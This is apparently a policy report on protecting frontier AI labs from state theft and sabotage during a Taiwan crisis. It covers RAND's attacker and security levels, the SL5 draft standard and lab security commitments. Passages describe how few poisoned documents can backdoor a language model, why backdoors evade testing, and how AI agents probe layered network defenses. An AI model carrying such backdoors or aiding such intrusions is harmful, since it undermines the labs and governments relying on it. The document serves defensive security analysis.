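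Frontier models learn from so much data that even excellent filters may not prevent poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. If 250 documents, or roughly 290,000 tokens, have to get through, an attacker must plant a thousand times as many, about 290 million tokens, which is still less than 0.0003 percent of the training data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment.

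Testing a finished model from the outside seldom reveals a backdoor, because the tester would have to find the trigger by chance. Examining the model's internal activity has exposed some backdoors, though mostly ones that researchers planted themselves. A lab can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check later that nobody has replaced them. This doesn't work during training, because the weights keep changing.

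Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of integrity protection, matched to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. The lowest should stop OC3 attackers with up to $1 million. The middle one should stop OC4 operations with about 100 people, a year and $10 million, and the highest is for OC5 operations. They want the US government to start with the lowest level because the other two depend on unfinished research. Labs therefore have no ready-made measures to protect their training from the kind of effort a state might make in a crisis.

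Corrupting a rival's model is poorly suited to a sudden crisis, since an attacker has to plant the corruption before or during training and wait for the rival to use the model. A backdoor prepared years earlier could be valuable once war began. Its discovery could also delay the lab, which might have to repeat an expensive training run. Even a false rumor of corruption could lead a careful military to stop using a model while engineers checked it.

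### A steadier crisis or a first strike

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr summarizes an early critique of MAIM written with two colleagues, Rehman and Mueller. They argue that MAIM's threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If leaders believed the threat anyway, they argue, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

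These two objections can both hold if the two governments interpret a threat differently, although a threat that nobody believes shouldn't frighten anyone. Washington might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff and continue, while Beijing believes it has made its position clear. Wildeford and Delaney raise this possibility. They add that most governments now regard training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. China would have to change that view before it could expect others to accept its sabotage as self-defense.

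Fear of sabotage could cause an attack. Arnold describes leaders who reason that the enemy will strike if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, so they should strike first. Each side knows that the other can reason the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race, and that MAIM gives frightened governments an option short of war. A government that can slow a project by hacking it has such an option. Without MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a country such as Russia that had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI might prefer a preventive war.

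*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters are wary of heavy protection for this reason. Arnold, who wants military-grade security for the riskiest models, would accept the risk of instability to stop theft. A lab can't easily prevent theft while staying open to sabotage, because many of the controls that keep spies away from the weights also keep saboteurs away from the training run.

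Mazarr prefers resilience to sabotage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could seize control, and so sees less to preempt. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each disperses and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient over trying to slow progress. If these analysts are right about gradual progress, a doctrine of sabotage would create a danger that might otherwise never appear, but if they are wrong, a state could find that its rival's well-protected program was decisively ahead and that only missiles could reach it.

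Relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be a bad idea during a confrontation over Taiwan, because its escalation ladder works only if the other government understands what each step means. In a quiet year, a damaged cooling system might look like a warning about AI research. During a blockade, American commanders could easily mistake it for the start of a wider attack, and they would have little time to find out. Agreements that might prevent such a mistake would take years to negotiate.

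### The same temptation in Washington

Writers on MAIM usually imagine China sabotaging American labs, because the United States is ahead. But the leading country can also have a preventive motive if it fears being overtaken. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented, with the American result first in each pair and the Chinese result second.

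| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and China faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 when mutual restraint would have given each 3. RAND's simplest version of the game also ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The result depends on the payoffs, however. If either side thought sabotage was likely to start a war, its payoff from attacking would be much lower, and restraint could become the better choice.

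Washington has less need to attack while it has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. A sudden Chinese advance could change that, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that one could come as a surprise. The United States might also struggle to judge how serious the advance was. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the Chinese state monitors its citizens closely and has strong ties to the leading companies. Poor information could make American leaders cautious or lead them to assume the worst.

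The United States already slows Chinese AI openly through export controls on chips. It has also begun to interfere mildly with Chinese training. American agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers less useful answers, which would spoil some of the data on which Chinese models train. This is much less aggressive than breaking into a Chinese lab, since the companies are defending their own services against customers who lied about who they were. A Chinese official might still see it as a first step toward more serious sabotage.

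Beijing would have particular reason to doubt an American promise of restraint. Chinese planners know about Stuxnet and have watched the United States bomb Iran's nuclear program while the two governments were in talks. If they expected the United States to treat a Chinese lab that took the lead in the same way, they would have a reason to hide their best work and prepare their own sabotage before a crisis began.

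## What lab security is designed to withstand

Unlike a government, a lab that expects theft or sabotage in a crisis can prepare only defenses, not attacks of its own. The fifth premise is that the labs have designed those defenses to withstand less effort than a state would make. RAND's two scales make it possible to compare an attacker's effort with a lab's defenses. There is less evidence about which defenses the labs have in place, and much of it comes from the labs themselves.

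### Five kinds of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them. RAND developed the scale in consultation with experts, and interviewed 32 of them for the study as a whole. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and six were government specialists in national security. The staff and budget figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

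| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
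| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The same state powers, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

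OC3 also includes a lone insider, such as a senior researcher, who has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND groups the two because defending against them costs about the same.

The categories describe operations rather than countries. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for their few highest-priority targets. A lab that can stop a routine operation by a well-known state hacking group may therefore still be unable to stop the same government when it makes the lab a priority.

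A shortage of experts probably limits the number of OC5 operations more than money does. An OC5 operation that lasts several years has a budget of $1 billion, as much as a hundred OC4 operations at $10 million each, so a leading state could pay for one by giving up some of its routine work. But the operation also needs 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. In a 2023 statement cited by RAND, the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A team of 1,000 would be less than 1 percent of them, but most of them presumably don't have that expertise.

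RAND's researchers also estimated each attacker's chance of success with each of the 38 attack vectors. The first row below gives the number of vectors with an estimated chance of success above 80 percent, and the other two give the estimates for particular vectors.

| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with a better than 80% chance of success | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Planting an employee | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
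| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These estimates are for an average technology company, not a frontier lab, but in the last row the company has already isolated its network, which is the main protection at the highest security level. An OC4 operation would usually fail to get in, but an OC5 operation would usually succeed.

### Five levels of defense

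RAND defines each of its security levels by the attackers a system should stop. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the measures that the researchers think are the minimum for stopping those attackers. A lab could carry out every measure on the list and still not stop them. RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard that a lab can pass.

| Level | Should stop most attacks by | What the benchmark adds, in general terms |
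|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, regular software updates and access logs |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests, security staff always available |
| SL3 | OC3 | Few people with access to the weights, a restricted interface for using them, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
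| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, protection for weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, only the most trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 does, and is designed on the assumption that an attacker already has some access or ability the lab doesn't expect. Employees who need the model work through software that lets them use the weights without copying them. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The lab also has to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

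At SL4, the lab stops relying on ordinary software for its most important protections. It builds the limit on outgoing data into a physical device, because an intruder who controls a program can change any limit set in it. SL4 calls for confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside chips to keep other software from reading the weights while the model runs. The experts strongly agreed that labs should adopt this next, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. The lab also vets its investors, periodically tests its employees' integrity, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

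SL5 goes further and bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. This protects the weights but could slow recovery from sabotage. Even so, RAND does not claim that SL5 would probably stop an OC5 operation, and it is just as cautious about the top level for algorithmic secrets. In 2024 the researchers thought no lab could reach SL5. They wrote that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not feasible, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies.

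The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but sharply disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, in which case some labs may already be close to safe. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean that a lab could spend heavily on SL5 and still not be protected from one. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

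Security levels can vary within a lab. Its encryption might meet SL4 while its hiring practices meet only SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a lab might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second of their five levels for its algorithmic secrets. A claim that a lab "is at SL3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it covers.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level achievable. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and people from data center companies. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips.

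The draft has a wider scope than RAND's 2024 study. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and it covers research and software as well as weights. But most of its requirements concern theft and tampering. It does not require backup power, so a lab could meet every control in version 0.1 and still lose a training run to a long blackout.

The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the internet. The draft doesn't allow any publicly accessible system on the protected network. A lab that wanted to sell the same model to the public would have to run another copy outside that network, and a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

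The protections are easiest to follow from the outside in.

For buildings, the draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and the walls block sound and radio signals. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, which keep anyone from slipping in behind them. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside.

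**Network.** Computers inside these rooms have no connection to any outside network. A lab can link several of its own sites, but the traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

The weights stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller networks within the isolated network, each inside a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, so a researcher can't write new code and run it on the spot. AI systems can run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

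A physical device caps the data that can leave an enclave. To stay under the cap, a lab could remove a model's step-by-step reasoning before sending out its answer. Anything too big has to travel on encrypted drives. The cap would make it very hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites' machines normally exchange enormous amounts of data.

An accelerator, the chip that runs an AI model, normally sits in a server with an ordinary processor, called the host, that controls it. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The draft requires accelerators that block the host's access to that memory, decrypt the model's weights only on the chip, encrypt the data they send to each other, and resist physical tampering.

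The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. All employees fill out a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company also interviews employees in the top two levels and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

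No lab could buy all of this today. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depends on the host's processor, and chip companies' commercial security designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Manufacturers have to add the missing features before they finalize a chip's design, so a lab has to ask for them years ahead.

### Three years, then six months

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's example of five years, counted from 2024, also ends in 2029. The task force's goal may already have slipped a little. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by one of its leaders, described the goal as giving American labs the option of SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028.

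The task force's second goal is for a lab to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would let a company prepare the buildings, chips and staff without accepting the full disruption to its research until the danger justified it. But if a lab decided on the first day of a 60-day blockade and took the full six months, it would reach SL5 about four months after the blockade ended. Even this timeline assumes that it had already made the slow preparations, including designing the chips.

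Unresolved questions about vetting and monitoring staff could delay the plan or weaken the result. Companies can't search government intelligence files on job applicants, so their vetting may miss an agent whom a foreign service has prepared for years. The draft suggests that the government may need to be involved. Thiergart argues that the American clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that they can't do without their many foreign engineers. State privacy laws, including California's, may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

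Training data is another problem, because even an isolated lab has to bring in data from outside, and some of it could be poisoned. Under the draft, the lab holds new data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review whatever the software flags. But the draft acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving this will take research breakthroughs.

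The task force also hasn't decided how low to set the outbound limits, and isn't sure that two encryption devices would be enough to protect a long-distance link against a leading state. If they aren't, a lab might have to keep its research in one place, which would make theft easier to prevent but give a saboteur a single target. So far, the draft treats this trade-off mostly as a problem for training rather than for surviving an attack.

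### What the labs promised in 2025

RAND and the task force describe what security labs would need. The companies' safety policies describe what security the companies intend to provide, and sometimes which attackers they exclude. Companies revise these policies often, so they may have changed since the dates in the table.

| Company and policy | Attackers or level in scope | Left out or unstated |
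|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods | State operations aimed specifically at Anthropic; insiders with special access to the weights or working for a state |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Strong security controls for models with "High" capability | No RAND level; no statement of which state operations the controls should stop |
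| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | OC5 operations |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | No attackers named |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A motivated attacker that is not a state | States |

None of these documents committed a lab to stopping an OC5 operation. Anthropic's was the most explicit about its limits. The version in the table narrowed the range of insiders that the standard covered. It took effect days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied the standard.

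Anthropic said it left out targeted state operations because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm such attackers could already do. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it doesn't cover the other uses a state might have for a stolen model in a crisis. For a future model that could greatly speed up AI research, the policy called for a higher standard that would protect the weights from state-level attackers.

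Google DeepMind was the only company in the table to use RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. But these recommendations were for the whole industry, and DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. That condition is understandable, because a company gains little from securing its model if a thief can steal an equally good one from a competitor, but it also means the least careful company can delay stronger security at the others.

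OpenAI set a higher category, "Critical", for models that could cause unprecedented harm. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it had not yet specified the security controls for such models, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had done so. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the promise how much security OpenAI would consider enough to continue.

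Chinese developers have published much less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined international commitments that included investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that also mentioned security. Neither set of commitments specifies which attackers the companies should be able to stop.

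### How secure the labs are

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that the labs had not fully implemented, most of which they could have finished within about a year. They included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up insider-threat programs. Most of the eight belong to SL3. RAND drew on interviews with people inside the companies but didn't say which labs were missing which measures.

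In May 2025, Thiergart gave the best-known estimate of the labs' overall security level. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few advanced ones starting on some SL4 measures and others much lower. By this account, a typical lab could stop a professional hacker working alone and was learning to stop a crime syndicate. She said that the companies don't publish this information and that the estimate was her own. She is in contact with their security teams through her work, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security, which may incline her to see weaknesses.

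In her talk, she said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. This suggests that some labs hadn't even reached SL2, since RAND's SL2 benchmark requires a lab to store weights only on servers. By contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels, though this was a guess about common practice rather than the result of an inspection.

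The companies' own accounts are more favorable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including early limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. RAND lists hardware limits of this kind under SL4, so Anthropic's account fits Thiergart's description of advanced labs adopting a few SL4 measures before completing the level. Outsiders can't tell from that account how low the limits are or whether a skilled intruder could get around them. The xAI policy said the company had already implemented enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker, but xAI published no evidence that would let a reader check this.

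Known security failures give some independent evidence of how secure the labs are. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing secret keys and users' chat histories was open to anyone on the internet. In August, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, and had taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers.

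Similar problems continued in 2026. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Around the same time, Mercor, which hires people to produce training data for leading labs, confirmed an attack through widely used open-source software. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to a preview of Claude Mythos through one of Anthropic's contractors. They could use the model, but there was no report that they had taken its weights.

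These cases show weaknesses that an attacker well below OC4 could exploit. Several involved suppliers, which at SL3 are supposed to be as secure as the lab itself. The cases are weaker evidence about the systems that hold the weights, because a company may guard those systems much better than its website or its contractors' accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have common security certifications, such as SOC 2, for which an outside auditor checks whether a company follows the controls it has described. These audits don't establish whether a foreign intelligence service could get in. In a separate study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identifies four things that make such rules work: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification that companies comply, and enforcement. Frontier labs have written requirements for themselves,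 but outsiders can do little to verify that the labs comply. No independent body is publicly known to have tested a lab against SL3 or any higher level.

The SL5 draft would not automatically change this. It makes the company's chief security officer, or a manager at the site, responsible for approving the protected rooms. The government normally approves its own. The task force lists this arrangement as an open question. A security chief whose employer is racing competitors might find it hard to declare a new data center unfit for use.

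But the fifth premise doesn't depend on the labs' exact level. If Thiergart's estimate was one level too low, or if the labs have gained a level since she made it, most would now be finishing SL3 and starting on SL4. They would be ready for a crime syndicate and partly ready for a state's routine operations. An OC5 operation could have ten times as many people as a routine state operation and a hundred times the budget.

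## Which security assumptions fail under wartime effort

A state becomes more dangerous in a crisis partly because it commits more people and money, and partly because some of the assumptions behind lab security hold only in peacetime. These are assumptions about how attackers, employees and governments will behave, and RAND and the SL5 Task Force state many of them explicitly.

### The attacker wants to stay hidden

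Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that they are trying to steal the weights secretly. Its feasibility scores combine whether the target has a weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is difficult, or only that governments are usually too cautious to try it.

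Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a lab has a certain weakness, an 80 percent chance that a state could exploit it, and a 25 percent chance that the state would be willing to try. With these invented numbers, the chance of a successful attack is 12 percent. If a crisis raises the chance that the state is willing to 90 percent, the chance of a successful attack rises to about 43 percent, even though the lab's security and the attacker's skill have not changed.

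Banerjee and Aarne count the risk of exposure among the main constraints on state attackers. A crisis weakens that constraint, unless the attacker fears a wider war. Attackers also still have a practical reason to stay hidden, since a lab that spots an intruder early can remove them. So the assumption that attackers will try to avoid detection probably holds while they are getting in and fails in the last few hours of a theft, when they no longer need the access.

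An alarm that wakes an engineer does little good if an attacker needs only an hour to copy the data. Cutting the connection automatically would work better, but it would sometimes happen by mistake. One mistaken cutoff a week, with a two-hour recovery, would make a service unavailable about 1.2 percent of the time. Many business customers would not accept that in peacetime, so a lab might turn on automatic cutoffs only when a crisis begins.

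RAND adds that a company finds it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. A Chinese developer probably can't keep a model from the Chinese government. If the government holds a copy of an unreleased model, American spies have a second place to steal it from.

### Top-priority operations are rare

RAND describes OC5 operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states, so a lab can treat one as unlikely in any given year. Lesser operations are common. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and presumably very few of those had anything like OC5 resources.

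A crisis can make a frontier lab one of a government's few top-priority targets. A major power could afford the operation. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an OC5 operation that spent $1 billion over four years would use about 7 percent of that amount each year. The shortage of skilled hackers would limit a government more than money would.

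A state can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). But real attempts affect one another, so the table compares the independent case with three hypothetical ones in which the first attempt also has a 10 percent chance.

| What happens between attempts | Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
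|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 10% every time | 65% |
| The attacker learns from each failure | Rises by 2 points each time, to 28% | 88% |
| The lab notices each failure and improves | Halves each time | 19% |
| Nothing, but the lab may lack the weakness altogether | 20% or 0%, with equal probability | 45% |

An attacker who fails may still learn how the network is laid out. A lab that notices the failure can close the hole the attacker tried to use and look for similar ones. In the last row, repeated attempts help only if the weakness exists, so after ten failures an eleventh attempt would probably fail too.

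A state that would be satisfied with any lab's model can try several companies, and a failed attempt at one may not alert the others. Gekker and colleagues write that AI organizations often don't learn of an attack discovered by another organization until it happens to them. Sharing warnings would bring the attacker's chances of success closer to 19 percent than to 88 percent, and the experts they consulted ranked such sharing as the second-highest priority in AI security.

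### There will be time to upgrade

Labs promise in their safety policies to strengthen security as models become more capable. This assumes that the danger grows about as fast as the models' capabilities, but a crisis over Taiwan could raise it within days. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment. They think SL5 would require at least five years and active government support. A 60-day blockade would be over before labs could reach SL5, even if they needed only the six months that the SL5 Task Force hopes for.

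Even good intelligence may not give labs enough warning to put the slowest security measures in place. The American government began warning its allies about Russia's invasion of Ukraine roughly four months beforehand, which was unusually early. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says the slowest measures "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent." RAND advises labs that need to climb several security levels quickly to begin the slow parts of the higher levels while they are still finishing the lower ones.

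A lab that had made these preparations would still have to decide when to activate them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lab would lose 5 units of research and sales by activating them, that the country would lose 100 units from a wartime theft, and that SL5 lowers the chance of such a theft by 50 percentage points. The country then benefits from activation if the chance of war is above 10 percent, so it should accept many false alarms. But if the lab would bear only a fifth of the loss from a theft, it would wait until war was more likely than not. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that companies invest too little in security because a backdoor planted for use in a war does not reduce their peacetime profits.

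A lab's slow security upgrade is most dangerous if an attacker is already inside its network, because an attacker that hasn't prepared is also short of time.

### Vetted staff can be trusted

The SL5 draft depends heavily on screening, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. An employee's next check has only an 11 to 15 percent chance of falling within a 60-day crisis. More fundamentally, vetting looks for signs of greed, debt or divided loyalty, and a person who shows none of them can still have parents in the attacking country.

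In 2017, people working for Chinese officials flew a man's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press the man to return home. The trip was part of Operation Fox Hunt, officially a search for fugitives accused of corruption. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, tells a congressional commission that Beijing has used both inducements and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and cites Fox Hunt as an example of coercion. He also warns about the detailed records people now keep of their conversations with AI systems, which can contain things they would otherwise tell only a therapist or a spouse. A thief could use these records to blackmail anyone, including people who have no relatives abroad.

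The crudest response would be to keep everyone from the rival country away from sensitive work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 people with sensitive access, 200 of them have close relatives in China, and Chinese intelligence would manage to coerce two of those 200. Excluding all 200 would remove 198 people who would never have harmed the lab and penalize them for where their families live. The Chinese service could still try to bribe one of the other 800. Two of the Soviet Union's spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

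Excluding foreign researchers can also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had worked on American military projects, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he became a founder of its missile program. Lohn recommends that the United States do more to attract and keep foreign researchers, partly to undercut China's recruiting.

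Gekker and colleagues want to adapt government-style vetting for the labs. Such vetting examines finances, foreign contacts and travel, and can include a polygraph test. It would catch some planted employees. They mention North Koreans who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. They also accept that excessive restrictions can slow research and drive away talented people.

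Threatening one employee's family achieves much less if no single employee can copy the weights. Threatened employees may keep quiet unless they can ask for help without losing their jobs. IFP wants clear procedures for reporting threats to the government, and perhaps special protection for the few people who could compromise a critical system alone. But a lab can do little for relatives who can't leave China, so some of its staff would remain open to pressure.

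### The government will help

In a war, the national security agencies whose help a lab would need for SL5 would also have to protect troops, ports and the power grid. In April 2026, before any crisis had added to CISA's work, Lohn described the agency, which is responsible for much of America's civilian cyber defense, as short-staffed after layoffs, uncertain of its leadership and disrupted by repeated government shutdowns.

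In wartime, a lab can also get help that is unavailable in peacetime. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can put a lab's order for an electrical transformer ahead of other customers' orders. Intelligence agencies may share secrets they would normally keep. When Microsoft found new Russian data-wiping malware in Ukraine in February 2022, the White House put the company in touch with other European governments within hours. Such speed depends on officials knowing whom to call, and Lohn notes that AI companies are often newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

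Deterrence is another way the US government could help, but Gekker and colleagues find that it has made no clear public commitment about how it would respond to the theft of model weights or an attack on a private lab. They propose a detailed internal policy, mostly secret, and a short public statement drawn from it. The statement carries some risk, because calling the labs strategic assets signals to an enemy that they are worth attacking. But without a policy, officials would have to devise a response during a crisis while arguing in public about who was responsible.

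The labs could therefore count on some help, but perhaps not during the first days. They can arrange some of it in advance, such as security clearances for a few employees. Banerjee and Aarne also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses. These would be far easier to schedule before a crisis.

### Keeping secrets is the main goal

RAND's security levels for model weights don't cover integrity or availability, as RAND acknowledges. Banerjee and Aarne want more attention on integrity rather than availability, because they think customers already push companies to keep services running, since every outage costs money. They are right about ordinary outages, but losing customers over a two-hour failure doesn't give a company a comparable reason to prepare for losing a whole site to sabotage. Training runs have no customers, so this pressure doesn't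 protect them.

Some measures that protect secrecy make sabotage more damaging. At SL5, RAND's benchmark rules out any alternative way to recover the keys that unlock the weights, since a thief could use it too. A saboteur who destroys the only key would therefore leave the owner unable to use the encrypted weights. The SL5 draft also sets different building requirements for labs that fear only theft and labs that also fear sabotage. A lab that prepared only for theft might find during a war that its building is inadequate against sabotage.

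Protecting weights from theft doesn't always conflict with protecting them from sabotage. A lab can split a key into five pieces so that any three of them unlock the weights. Suppose that an undivided key has a 10 percent chance of being stolen and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being destroyed, and that each piece of a split key faces the same odds. A thief would have to steal three pieces and a saboteur would have to destroy three, and each has only about a 0.9 percent chance of succeeding. This calculation assumes that the loss of one piece doesn't make the loss of another more likely, so the lab would have to keep the pieces in different places with different guardians.

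### Attack tools improve slowly

Five-year security plans assume that attacks in 2029 will resemble those in 2024. RAND scored how feasible attacks were at the time of publication, and warned that some scores might change substantially.

In the British and American government tests of July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, even the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, ten runs would produce at least one success 65 percent of the time, as in the independent case above, and anyone who can run the model can repeat the attempt cheaply. With only ten attempts as data, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a frontier lab's security staff would react to what they saw.

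Companies layer their defenses, expecting that an intruder will rarely get past all of them. Lohn argues that this assumption fails against an AI that keeps probing and learning where the holes are, citing the Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job. The tools and techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches.

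Suppose a network has four layers of security and each attempt to pass a layer succeeds 10 percent of the time. An intruder who has to pass all four in a single try succeeds, on average, once in 10,000 tries. An intruder who can keep their position after each layer needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 40 in all. The layers protect the lab mainly if someone notices the intruder partway through and forces a fresh start, so a lab that expects AI attackers should probably spend more on detection than on a fifth layer.

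Defenders can use the same tools. Lohn says most major intrusions have exploited simple lapses, such as default passwords or missing multifactor login, which an AI system could find and help fix. AI can also write patches for software flaws, but someone still has to install them. Attackers study each new patch to learn what it fixes, then attack organizations that haven't installed it. If AI cuts the time this takes from ten days to one, a lab that installs patches after seven days goes from having three days to spare to being exposed for six.

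The lab could install security patches immediately, but a patch might be faulty. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That risk may be worth taking in a crisis, preferably by patching some machines before the rest.

The labs' own defensive research creates another target. Lohn points out that companies using AI to search for flaws have found thousands that nobody has repaired yet. Unlike model weights, a list of these flaws is a small file that can be used without special chips. It would be most valuable in the first days of a war, before repairs were ready, and a lab should guard it at least as carefully as its weights.

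It is unclear whether AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders. Lohn said in April that the danger to American networks was still more hypothetical than realized. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the labs' warnings about their models' hacking abilities are partly marketing. The government test in July is better evidence than those warnings because the testers weren't selling the models. The test is enough to reject a security plan that assumes five years of slow progress.

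### Emergency measures

A lab that hasn't finished its preparations when a crisis begins can still cut off outside access to its models, move or destroy copies of the weights, or halt training. Each of these measures protects against some attacks but has drawbacks.

| Measure | Revenue | Military use | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut outside access | Sales stop | Lost, unless the military has a separate copy | Outside testers lose the model |
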